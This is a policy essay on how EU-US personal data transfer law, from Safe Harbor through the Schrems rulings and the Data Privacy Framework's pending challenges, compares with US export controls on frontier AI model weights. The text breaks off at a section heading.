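# What EU-US data transfer rules and data localization laws teach about controlling where AI model weights go

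## What personal data and model weights are, and which laws govern their movement

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. The strongest models can help with cyberattacks and weapons research as well as office work, so governments have begun to ask whether they can control which countries the weights reach. The United States wrote a licence rule for weights in January 2025, and China published draft export controls covering some AI models in October 2026.

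Governments have much longer experience controlling the movement of personal data than of model weights. For about twenty-five years the European Union has restricted transfers of information about people in Europe to other countries, above all the United States, and some other governments have ordered companies to store such information at home. Personal data and model weights are both easy to copy and quick to send, and customs officers see neither cross a border. They fall under separate bodies of law, data protection law and export control, which legislators wrote for different purposes.

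### Personal data and the routes out of Europe

The main European law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Its Article 4 defines personal data as any information about a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. This includes a name and address, a phone's location history, and the identifier that a website stores in a browser. The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the definition as it stands. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

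Chapter V of the GDPR governs transfers of personal data to "third countries", meaning countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A company may make such a transfer only by one of the routes the chapter lists, and the conditions apply again if the recipient sends the data on to another country.

The easiest legal way to transfer personal data out of the EU is under an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects the data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards. The Commission considers the country's respect for the rule of law, how much access its authorities have to the data, whether it has an independent regulator, and whether people can enforce their rights in court. It must review each decision at least every four years, and withdraw or suspend it if the protection is no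 longer adequate. The EU's Court of Justice can also annul a decision, as it did with those for two US arrangements, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield.

Where no adequacy decision exists, the exporter has to provide the protection itself. It usually does this through standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission that bind the foreign recipient to European rules. A corporate group can instead adopt binding internal rules, which a regulator must approve. Codes of conduct and certification are also options. In every case, the people whose data is sent abroad must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies.

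Article 49 then adds narrow exceptions. A person can explicitly consent after hearing about the risks. A company can send what it needs to perform a contract with that person, pursue a legal claim, or protect the life of someone who cannot consent. As a last resort, it can make a one-off transfer concerning a limited number of people if it has a compelling reason and tells the regulator.

Exporters ordinarily do not ask the state for permission to send a particular file. They choose the legal route themselves and must defend that choice later if a regulator disagrees with it.

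### What counts as a transfer

All of this applies only to a "transfer", a word that the GDPR leaves undefined. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national privacy regulators sit together, supplied a working definition. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) contain three criteria, and a transfer must meet all of them:

1. The exporter is subject to the GDPR for the activity in question.
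2. The exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes it available, to a different organisation, the importer.
3. The importer is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it there. (An international organisation counts as well.)

"Makes it available" has a broad meaning. If a technician in a third country logs in to fix a fault and customer records appear on the screen, the company that gave the technician's firm access has made a transfer, even though the records never left a server in Europe. Sharing the password to a file can also be enough.

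A transfer requires data to pass from one organisation to a different one, so some data flows that look like exports do not count. In one of the EDPB's examples, Maria, who lives in Italy, wants to book a hotel room in New York. If she fills in the hotel's own web form, there is no transfer, because she is giving out her own data and no exporter is involved. If she books through a European travel agency, the agency makes a transfer when it passes her details to the hotel. In another example, George, who works for a Polish company, opens its databases from his laptop on a business trip abroad. He is part of the company, so no other organisation has received the data and Chapter V does not apply. A subsidiary that sends its staff records to a parent company overseas does make a transfer, since two firms in one group can count as separate organisations.

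George's employer must still follow the GDPR's general security rules wherever he opens the laptop, and the EDPB adds that a company may conclude from those rules that staff cannot take laptops to certain countries.

The Court of Justice had already considered web publication in 2003. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda, made web pages for parishioners at the end of 1998. The pages described 18 of her colleagues, gave some phone numbers, and said that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working part-time. Lindqvist was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450), partly for transferring personal data to third countries without authorisation. She appealed, and the Swedish appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether putting a page on the web was a transfer under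 the 1995 directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

Sweden and the European Commission thought that uploading a web page was a transfer, even if nobody abroad had ever opened it. The British government replied that the directive concerned sending data to third countries, not making it accessible from them, and the Dutch government also held that uploading a page was not a transfer.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice agreed with the British and Dutch position. Part of its reasoning was technical. The pages were not sent to anyone automatically, and a reader had to fetch them through the hosting company's machines. The court gave more weight to the consequences. If uploading a page were a transfer, it would be a transfer to every country with an internet connection, and a finding that even one of those countries lacked adequate protection would oblige the member states to keep all personal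 data off the internet. The special regime for transfers would then have become a general regime for the internet, which the judges did not believe the legislators had intended.

The Lindqvist ruling concerned only an individual who uploaded data to a host established in the EU, and the judges did not consider the host's own operations. Lindqvist still had to follow the rest of data protection law, because publishing to an indefinite number of people is not a private or household matter. The ruling fits oddly with the EDPB's guidelines, under which a technician abroad viewing one customer record amounts to a transfer, even though publishing a page that the whole world can read does not. Perhaps the difference is that a transfer needs a particular recipient, though the judges did not put it that way.

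### Model weights as a file

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the American licence rule issued that January by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It explains that developers first write a model's architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. At that stage the output is close to meaningless. In training, they feed the model large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights, which set how much each operation's result counts, until the output becomes good.

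BIS singled out the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can reverse-engineer them, but producing new weights for a leading model takes another training run on a large cluster of advanced chips.

The size of the file is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the storage that each one takes. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters at one byte each. (Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their best models, so the figure is only an illustration.) The file is then 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the sum is:

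2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits
1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

This assumes the line runs at full speed throughout. On a 1-gigabit connection, the same file takes about four and a half hours. Rounding each weight to four bits halves the file size and the transfer time, but usually reduces quality somewhat.

The numbers are similar for a real model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its V4-Pro. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026), the chipmaker's page for a version of the August 2026 release, lists 1.65 trillion parameters. NVIDIA describes V4-Pro as using a mixture of four-bit and eight-bit numbers. If the August release uses the same mixture, the file is between 0.8 and 1.65 terabytes and would take 11 to 22 minutes to send over the 10-gigabit line.

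V4-Pro is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. DeepSeek publishes them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the few lines of code needed to load them. The leading American companies mostly offer hosted access instead, which means customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Most concern about weights involves frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time.

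Hosted access to a model has no good counterpart in personal data. The EDPB treats viewing a medical record on a screen in another country as a transfer because the viewer learns what the record contains. A user who queries a hosted model gets answers but does not get the weights.

### Export control in outline

Under export controls, the government keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. A company that wants to send one abroad must determine where it is going, who the end user will be and what that user will do with it. Depending on the answers, the company may ship freely, rely on a standing exception, or need an export licence, which is government permission given before the item leaves. Shipping without a required licence can bring fines and, if deliberate, prison. For the most advanced weights, BIS wanted to go further than usual and require a licence for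 any end user in any destination. Officials would have judged each application by the destination's sensitivity, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient agreed to.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as any sending or taking of an item out of the United States, in any manner. The definition also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents are exempt, as are people with protected status such as refugees. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

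A European privacy regulator would recognise this definition of "release". CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* (2016) reproduces the section, under which technology is released when a foreign person learns it by looking at an item or through a conversation. Using a password or similar access information to bring about a release needs the same authorisation as an export.

EU data transfer rules and US export controls treat employees differently. If George had worked for an American company and taken controlled technology abroad on his laptop, that would have been an export, even if only he opened it. The rules also differ for an engineer with Indian citizenship who reads her employer's files at the office. If she reads personal data in Warsaw, no transfer takes place, because she is part of the company and is in the EU. But if she reads controlled technology in Texas and is not a US permanent resident,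 her employer has made an export to India.

These differences follow from each law's purpose. Chapter V aims to ensure that people keep the GDPR's protection when their data goes abroad, so a foreign clinic does a patient no harm by holding their records if it guards them as carefully as a European one would. Export controls are concerned with what the recipient could do with the item. If the worry is that a hostile army will use a model to plan operations, the army's promise to store the weights securely does not help. BIS wanted licences even for sales to allies because of diversion, in which an item goes to an acceptable buyer and ends up with an unacceptable one. It noted that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

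The two approaches overlap. A licence that depends on the recipient's security measures resembles a transfer with safeguards, and data must stay where it is if European law provides no way to transfer it. Still, privacy regulators have focused on keeping data safe where it arrives, while licensing officials have focused on who may have an item at all. Could the privacy regulators' tools (country approvals, standard contracts, fines and orders to store data at home) restrict the international movement of frontier model weights and the data used to train them, and what would make such controls fail?

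## Approving a whole country: the three EU-US frameworks and the courts

Companies have less to do under an adequacy decision than under the other transfer tools, because the European Commission checks the country beforehand. It studies the country's laws and how the authorities apply them, often negotiates with the government, asks the EDPB for an opinion, and submits a draft to a committee of member state officials.

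The adopted decision binds all member states and their privacy regulators. A regulator that thinks the Commission made a mistake cannot stop transfers for that reason, because only the EU's courts can declare the decision invalid.

The European Commission has never approved data transfers to the United States as a whole. Congress has not passed a general privacy law, so the Commission and the US Department of Commerce agreed on privacy principles, and the Commission approved transfers to American firms that promised to follow them. There have been three such frameworks. The Court of Justice struck down the first two, and the third is before it on appeal.

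| Framework | Approved | Struck down | Time in force | Gap before the next approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | 6 October 2015 (*Schrems I*) | 15 years | 9 months |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020 (*Schrems II*) | 4 years | 6 days short of 3 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | Still in force in November 2026 | Over 3 years | – |

### How a firm joins

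*Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that ended Safe Harbor, reproduces the procedure for joining it. A corporate officer sent a signed letter to the Department of Commerce. The officer had to state what the firm did with data from Europe, where the public could read its privacy policy, which independent body would hear complaints, which government agency had legal power over the firm, and how the firm verified its own compliance. An in-house check was enough. The firm received Safe Harbor's benefits from the day it certified itself. The department kept a list of members and updated it from their annual letters.

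Joining Safe Harbor was voluntary, but if a member publicly promised to follow its principles and then broke them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could treat this as a deceptive business practice. The later frameworks kept this design. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes the Data Privacy Framework as distinctive for its changes at the government level, not for what it asks of companies.

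By 26 September 2013, 3,246 companies had certified themselves under Safe Harbor, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo. Two months later, the European Commission published a review of the scheme and reported that a significant number of certified companies followed the principles only partly or not at all. Every company involved in PRISM, an American programme for collecting intelligence from internet firms, also appeared to be certified, so Safe Harbor had become "one of the conduits" through which US agencies reached European data.

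The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but also that revoking it would hurt member companies on both sides of the Atlantic. It therefore left the approval in place and opened talks with Washington. Safe Harbor was still in force nearly two years later, when the Court of Justice invalidated it. It is hard for a government to withdraw an approval that thousands of firms rely on, even after finding it defective. Officials who approved a list of countries to receive model weights would probably face the same pressure from their own exporters.

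### Safe Harbor and *Schrems I*

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian, had used Facebook since 2008. European users contracted with Facebook Ireland, which sent some or all of their data to servers in the United States. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, collected communications. On 25 June Schrems asked Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner to stop Facebook's transfers.

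The Commissioner declined to investigate. He saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's own data, and he thought the Commission's approval of Safe Harbor had already settled whether the United States protected personal data adequately. Schrems sued, and the Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether that approval bound national regulators.

The judges first held that a national regulator must examine such a complaint with complete independence, even when the Commission has approved the country, but cannot overrule the Commission. If the regulator rejects the complaint, the person must be able to challenge the rejection in a national court. If the regulator agrees with the complaint, national law must let the regulator itself go to court. In both cases, a national court that shares the doubts about the approval refers the matter to the Court of Justice. One user's complaint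 could therefore lead the Court to invalidate an approval covering thousands of firms.

The 1995 directive had never defined "adequate," and the judges interpreted it to mean that a non-EU country's domestic law or international commitments must ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Under a weaker test, companies could escape European law by sending data abroad for processing. The country may use different means from the EU's, but they have to work in practice.

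The court said that, under this standard of essential equivalence, the Commission must examine both a country's rules and how the country applies them. The Commission must check periodically that its finding still holds, and a court reviewing the finding must take account of events since the Commission adopted it. The judges said that this review should be strict because the transfers affect so many people's fundamental rights.

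Safe Harbor failed because its principles bound only the companies that had signed up, not the US government. The principles also contained an exception for national security, public interest and law enforcement, and the Department of Commerce had written in an annex that American firms had to obey US law where it conflicted with the principles. A firm that received a valid demand from an intelligence agency therefore had to set the principles aside. When the Commission approved the scheme, it made no finding that US law limited such demands or that Europeans could challenge them. The FTC could not help, because its powers covered only commercial disputes.

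The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a law compromises the essence of the right to private life if it gives authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications. It also held that a law fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves. EU law does not allow a measure that violates the essence of a right, however good the reasons for it.

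The formal ground was narrower than this language suggests. The judges ruled that the Commission had never stated that the United States "ensures" adequate protection, and that this omission alone made the decision invalid, whatever the quality of the privacy principles. They did not rule directly that US surveillance law fell short. They also invalidated an article in which the Commission had restricted when national regulators could suspend transfers to certified firms. The rest of the decision could not stand without these parts.

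### Privacy Shield and *Schrems II*

When the Irish Commissioner reopened the complaint, Facebook Ireland explained that it sent much of the data under standard contractual clauses, so its transfers did not depend on Safe Harbor alone. Schrems rewrote his complaint on 1 December 2015, arguing that US law required Facebook to give data to the NSA and the FBI regardless of its contract.

The Commissioner provisionally agreed with him in May 2016 and went to the High Court, the step the Court of Justice had described in *Schrems I*. On 12 July, the European Commission approved Privacy Shield, which had more detailed rules for companies than Safe Harbor and created an Ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Irish case had begun as a challenge to the standard clauses alone, but Facebook relied on the new approval in its defence, and the Court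 of Justice decided to examine the approval too.

The case turned on two American surveillance powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, has to approve. The Irish High Court found that two programmes ran under this power:

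- Under PRISM, internet companies had to give the NSA all communications to and from a "selector", an identifier such as an email address.
- Under UPSTREAM, the telecommunications companies that run the internet's main cables and switches had to let the NSA copy and filter the traffic to find communications linked to a selector.

No statute governs what the agencies do under Executive Order 12333. According to the High Court, the order allowed the NSA to tap cables on the floor of the Atlantic and collect data on its way to the United States. This collection needed no help from the company sending or receiving the data.

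Facebook and others had pointed out that national security lies largely outside EU law, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 16 July 2020 that the GDPR applies when one company sends data to another for commercial purposes, even if a foreign intelligence agency may later read it. The High Court had also asked whether to measure the United States against EU law or against the national laws and security practices of the member states, and the Court of Justice chose EU law. This made the test harder for the United States to meet, since member states themselves have struggled to meet the court's demands on surveillance (Allioui 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*).

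Under EU law, a statute that lets the state interfere with privacy must itself define how far the interference can go and set minimum safeguards. Section 702 failed this test. The surveillance court approved whole programmes based on annual certifications, without checking whether the agencies had properly targeted particular people, and the statute contained no limits that protected foreigners. A presidential directive, PPD-28, told agencies to keep their collection "as tailored as feasible", but the US government accepted that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce in court. PPD-28 also allowed bulk collection where an agency had no specific identifier to search for, and under Executive Order 12333 no judge reviewed the agencies' access to data in transit.

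Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson was supposed to make up for the missing remedies. The court considered whether this official could do the work of an independent tribunal, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The Ombudsperson was an under-secretary in the State Department who was appointed by and reported to the Secretary of State. Nothing in the Commission's decision protected the Ombudsperson from dismissal, and there was no sign that the Ombudsperson could issue orders that bound the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct violations, but Europeans could not rely on this political commitment in court.

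Uren (2026), in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702*, writes that the demand looks ridiculous to an American intelligence professional, because there is no obvious reason why the targets of foreign intelligence should have a right of appeal. The court would answer that the GDPR protects everyone whose data leaves Europe, and most of those people are not intelligence targets.

Both rulings depended on what the US government could order companies to do, not on how any company had handled data. Firms that had followed every principle therefore lost their approval on the same day as firms that had ignored them all. The firms could make promises about their own conduct, but they could not amend Section 702. Similarly, a foreign data centre operator's promise to guard model weights would not bind its government, which might have the legal power to demand them.

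The judges upheld the standard clauses even though these do not bind foreign governments either, which the Irish Commissioner thought made them invalid. They reasoned that in an adequacy decision the Commission finds that a particular country's law is good enough, and that finding can be wrong. The Commission makes no such finding when it issues standard clauses. It provides terms for use in any country and leaves the exporter to judge whether they will work in a given one.

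The exporter therefore has to check before any transfer, with the recipient's help, whether the law of the destination allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it does not, the exporter must add further protections. If those are not enough, the exporter must suspend the transfers or end the contract, and the recipient must return or destroy the data it already holds. The recipient must also warn the exporter when it can no longer comply. If the exporter continues anyway, the national regulator must stop the transfers. The court found that these mechanisms made the clauses effective enough to be valid. In practice, the ruling moved the job of assessing foreign surveillance law from the Commission to each exporting company.

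The judges also refused to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transition period. They thought its end would leave no legal vacuum, because the narrow exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR remained. Companies that had relied on Privacy Shield alone had to find another legal basis at once.

### A third attempt, with a new court

The second gap lasted almost three years. In *Trump could paralyze a key U.S. surveillance watchdog*, Meyer (2025) calls the next approval a last-minute reprieve for Meta, Facebook's parent company, because the Irish regulator had ordered the company to stop its transfers by October 2023.

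The Commission would not approve the United States again until the American government changed its own surveillance rules, which President Joe Biden did by signing Executive Order 14086 on 7 October 2022. The order lists the purposes for which agencies may collect signals intelligence and prohibits others, such as suppressing dissent or giving American companies a commercial advantage. It requires collection to be necessary and proportionate, and extends these protections to foreigners. It also set up a two-stage complaints system, with a new Data Protection Review Court as the second stage.

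Despite its name, this court is part of the executive branch. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) give two reasons in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. Ordinary federal courts can hear only people who can show a concrete injury, and someone who suspects secret surveillance usually cannot. Creating a special court by statute would almost certainly have led to litigation over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal. The government instead created the court by executive order and a Department of Justice regulation. The Attorney General appoints the judges from outside the executive branch for fixed, renewable terms, does not supervise their daily work, and can remove them only for causes such as misconduct. Their rulings bind the intelligence agencies.

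The European Commission adopted its decision on 10 July 2023. The new court addressed the Ombudsperson's two defects, since its judges were protected from dismissal and could give binding orders. It is less clear how much surveillance has changed. Uren thinks Executive Order 14086 did not materially change what American agencies collect, and secrecy means that a complainant is unlikely to receive a substantive answer. The intelligence community's annual report recorded one European complaint in 2024. This may be because few people know of the procedure, or because few would bother with one that tells them so little.

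### The *Latombe* case

The first challenge came from Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament who also sits on the board of France's privacy regulator but sued as a private individual. He went directly to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and asked it to annul the Commission's decision.

Latombe argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent, partly because of the role of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog with five seats. The Attorney General has to consult the board before appointing judges to the review court, and the board also reviews how the complaints system works. Latombe claimed that the appointments could not be impartial because the board was part of the executive. The General Court rejected this on 3 September 2025, noting that the board's membership had to be bipartisan and could not include serving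 members of the government. It also examined how the judges are appointed and supervised and what force their rulings have, and concluded that the review court was an independent and impartial tribunal.

Latombe also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court found that *Schrems II* did not require such authorisation. It held that review by the new court after collection was enough, and that Executive Order 14086 limited collection sufficiently.

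His remaining arguments concerned data security and decisions made entirely by computer, such as automated refusals of credit. On automated decisions, the judges observed that the GDPR often still applies to the firm making the decision. US laws on credit, employment, housing and insurance cover many other cases. The judges thought the remaining cases were too few to make the whole framework inadequate.

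This victory is of limited value because the judges assessed American law as it stood when the framework was adopted in July 2023. Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC, summarises the ruling in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025) as confirming that the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption". The judges did not consider later events, and much had happened by September 2025.

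Allioui regards this as a break with earlier case law, and it is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Schrems I* that judges must take account of events after a decision is adopted. Nash attributes it to the type of lawsuit. In a direct action for annulment, the EU courts review whether the decision was lawful when the Commission made it, whereas Schrems's case reached them through a regulator and a national court. If Nash is right, a challenge that followed Schrems's route could bring in everything that has changed in Washington since 2023.

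Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. He argues again that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent, and that bulk collection needs prior authorisation. He objects that the President can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect in bulk. He also maintains that a tribunal must be established by law, whereas the General Court had held that the legal form of the founding text did not matter so long as its safeguards were good enough.

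That last ground may be the most dangerous for the framework because it challenges the design of the review court, not the detail of its rules. *EU-US Data Transfers*, a response from noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, also objects that only a presidential order guarantees the judges' independence. Nash notes that a president can revoke such an order at will, and that Donald Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term. Nash thinks Trump is unlikely to revoke this one unless he wants to end the EU's approval.

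The appeal could also fail before the judges reach any of this. The General Court skipped the question of whether Latombe was affected directly enough to sue, and the Court of Justice could decide that he was not.

### What changed in Washington

The oversight board was the first part of the framework to weaken. In January 2025 Trump told its three Democratic members to resign, then dismissed them. One seat was already vacant, so the board had one member left, and it needs three for a quorum. A European Commission spokesman said at the time that the framework's terms applied regardless of who sat on the board. But the General Court had cited the board as one of its reasons for trusting the review court, and WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* lists the board's independence among the structural elements behind the adequacy finding.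 The review court's regulation is unchanged, but the board cannot oversee the court without a quorum.

The second change was at the FTC, where Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. A federal statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 case and held that the President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

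The European Commission relied on the old rule in its 2023 decision, which described the FTC as an independent authority and gave the limits on removal as the reason. *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage. The law firm WSGR reported that Schrems responded by declaring that "the basis for any EU-U.S. data transfer deal is dead", and that the Commission said it would carefully analyse the ruling. In July the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, wrote to the Commission to ask for a review of the framework.

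The EU's Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and Schrems reads the Supreme Court as having made every independent authority in the US executive unconstitutional, not only the FTC. If he is right, this conflict is harder to resolve than the one over surveillance, because Congress could in principle amend Section 702 but cannot override the Court's reading of the Constitution with an ordinary law.

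Christakis, Propp and Swire reply that the *Slaughter* ruling does not apply to the Data Protection Review Court, and give three reasons. First, the ruling restricts Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the President, whereas the review court's judges are protected by the executive's own regulation. Under *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 case about the Watergate tapes, a regulation binds the executive as long as it remains in force. Second, the majority expressly left open whether officials who act as judges can have protected terms. Third, the review court's judges count as "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints to a narrow role, and the ruling left standing older cases that allow such officers protection from dismissal.

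Their reading of what the Supreme Court decided is convincing. However, they had proposed this kind of court in 2022, so they were defending their own design, and they took the General Court's approval of it as given. Their first reason also reveals a weakness in the design, which is that the government can repeal the regulation that binds it. The three scholars answer that the Department of Justice could do so only through a public process with stated reasons, and that the Commission made its approval conditional on the regulation staying in place. Europeans would therefore have some warning, but no right to keep the protection.

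They also separate the framework into a commercial side, where the FTC supervises companies, and a government access side, which covers surveillance and remedies against it. *Schrems I* and *Schrems II* concerned only government access, and *Slaughter* bears directly only on the commercial side. If the Court of Justice struck down the framework because the FTC is no longer independent, companies could keep transferring data under standard clauses, since the protections of Executive Order 14086 apply whichever legal route the data takes. If it found that US surveillance law is still inadequate, transfers under those clauses would also be at risk.

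WSGR is less sure that the FTC's loss of independence would leave the clauses unaffected. It advises companies to consider whether the ruling changes their own assessments of American law, which have generally assumed an independent FTC.

Lawyers disagree about how much the commercial side matters. Austin Mooney of the law firm Dechert told Uren that Schrems's argument "seems like a stretch", because the FTC's independence was not central to the framework or to earlier challenges. Dvoretzky and colleagues see at least a reasonable possibility that the Court of Justice will strike the framework down, and advise companies to plan on that assumption. They do not expect the Commission to withdraw its approval, even though its decision obliges it to monitor American law and to suspend or repeal the approval if necessary. The Commission has repeatedly approved the United States over the objections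 of regulators and campaigners, and in 2013 it kept Safe Harbor going after a damning review.

*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports a joint appearance in November 2026 by Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, and Louisa Klingvall, who heads the responsible unit at the Commission. Greenstein saw no "practical impact" from the ruling, since the FTC still has the duty and the power to enforce companies' promises. He added that a complaint goes through the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration before it reaches the FTC. Klingvall acknowledged "worrying signals" and said the Commission's assessment was ongoing, but she too treated the ruling as a matter for the framework's commercial side. Both were defending a system they are responsible for running, and neither explained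 how an FTC whose members the President can dismiss at will fits the description in the 2023 decision.

As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems's team had drafted a new complaint but not filed it. Firms have kept joining. Allioui counted more than 2,800 certified companies in October 2025, and the Department of Commerce reported more than 3,700 in November 2026. Many of them have also signed standard clauses in case the court strikes down this approval as it did the previous two.

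## Contracts, assessments and fines: how firms complied, delayed or evaded

After *Schrems II*, most firms that had relied on Privacy Shield turned to standard contractual clauses. Neither the court nor the regulators allowed a grace period, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Google moved its advertising and measurement products to the clauses on 12 August 2020, four weeks after the ruling. Late that year, several business groups surveyed nearly 300 companies and found that 85% used the clauses.

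Signing standard contractual clauses takes little work, since the two firms only fill in who they are, what data will travel and how the recipient will secure it. The European Commission issued a new version on 4 June 2021 to take account of the Schrems II judgment. Under its Clause 14, both firms declare that they have no reason to believe the recipient country's law will stop the recipient from keeping its promises. They must record their reasoning in a transfer impact assessment. The recipient also promises to tell the exporter about government demands for the data where the law allows it, and to contest demands that look unlawful.

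A corporate group that relies on its own approved internal rules, known as binding corporate rules, has to assess foreign law just as carefully.

### Six steps for the exporter

The court had left each exporter to judge foreign surveillance law and to fill any gaps, without saying how. EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) divide the job into six steps:

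1. Map every transfer, including cases where someone abroad can only view the data, and check that the recipient gets no more than it needs.
2. Identify the legal route. If the Commission has approved the country, the exporter can stop here and simply watch whether the approval survives.
3. Otherwise, assess whether the country's law or the practice of its authorities would defeat the safeguards for this particular transfer.
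4. If so, add supplementary measures, which can be technical, contractual or organisational. If none of them closes the gap, do not transfer.
5. Complete any formalities. An exporter may add terms to the standard clauses, but it needs a regulator's authorisation if it changes them or contradicts them.
6. Repeat the assessment at suitable intervals, and be ready to stop promptly if the recipient breaks its promises or the extra measures no longer work.

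The EDPB changed the third step between its draft of November 2020 and the final version of June 2021. The draft told exporters not to rely on subjective factors such as how likely the authorities were to look at their data. The final version gave more weight to what the authorities do in practice, which *International data transfers* (CNPD, 2021), from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, lists among the main changes. An exporter facing a problematic law may now proceed without extra measures if it can demonstrate and document that it has no reason to believe the authorities will apply the law to its data and its recipient.

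This concession is reasonable for a bakery that sends its payroll to an American accountant. But it also lets the firm that wants to make the transfer decide whether the transfer is safe, which means judging surveillance programmes that are secret. The campaign group noyb had already objected that the EDPB seemed to treat stopping a transfer as optional, although the court had required it.

### When encryption helps

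The law was most demanding about technical measures. The EDPB worked through seven scenarios, all of which assume that the foreign authorities' powers exceed what EU law accepts.

| What the exporter does | What the protection depends on | EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| Stores an encrypted backup with a foreign host | The exporter, or someone it trusts in the EEA or a country with equivalent protection, keeps the keys | Effective |
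| Sends data with identities replaced by codes, for example for research | Only the exporter can link codes to people, and the authorities cannot work out who they are from other information | Effective |
| Sends data over cables that foreign agencies can tap | Encryption in transit that withstands those agencies' resources | Effective |
| Sends data to someone whom local law shields, such as a doctor or lawyer | The shield also covers the recipient's keys and passwords | Effective |
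| Splits data among processors in different countries | No part identifies anyone, and the countries' authorities do not combine the parts | Effective |
| Sends data to a cloud provider that must read it to do its work | Nothing available | No effective technical measure |
| Lets a foreign company, often in the same group, read data for business purposes | Nothing available | No effective technical measure |

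In the five cases that work, the authorities cannot read the data, cannot connect it to a person, or cannot legally demand it. A cloud provider that only stores an encrypted file, without the key, can hand over nothing useful. But most customers also want the provider to search their email, calculate their payroll or answer their customers, and ordinary software can do these things only with decrypted data. The provider then encrypts the data in transit and on disk but also holds the key. American companies covered by Section 702 must turn over data in their "possession, custody or control", and the EDPB warned that this may extend to the keys.

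Where the recipient must read the data to do its work, the EDPB declared itself "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure". It did not rule out that future technology could do the same work without that access. Contract terms cannot stop a lawful order. A recipient can list the laws that apply to it or supply statistics on past government demands, but this only helps the exporter understand the risk.

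Taken strictly, the EDPB's finding ruled out a large part of ordinary business between European firms and American cloud providers, unless the exporter could show that Section 702 would not be applied to its data in practice. A small manufacturer could perhaps argue that, but Facebook could not, because the Irish courts had already found that the NSA obtained communications from internet companies under this law.

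### What firms did with these instructions

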